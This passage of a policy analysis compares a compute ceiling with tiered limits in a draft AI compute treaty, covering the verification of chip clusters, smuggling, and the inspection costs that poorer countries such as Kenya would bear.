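It is hard to say whether a ceiling or tiers would be easier to verify. A ceiling requires checks in far more places, including military data centres that the leading states will want to protect. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, but Scher and colleagues admit that this could hurt the agreement if countries thought it unfair. They think clusters of 100,000 chips would be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. However, a ceiling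 would make smuggling between members less important. If inspectors were watching large clusters in both Malaysia and China, it would matter less which country a chip went to than whether it ended up in a cluster they could see.

What developing countries would lose depends mostly on what they want from AI. A country that mainly runs existing models would lose little under the draft, since members could normally buy chips for permitted uses, and it would be better off than under a quota. A country that wants to train leading models would lose that chance for as long as the agreement lasted, possibly decades. Poor countries would also have to pay for inspections and records at home, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that some may need foreign money or technical help. Unless a treaty guaranteed that help, Kenya could be found in breach of an equal rule it was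 following, because it could not afford to prove it.
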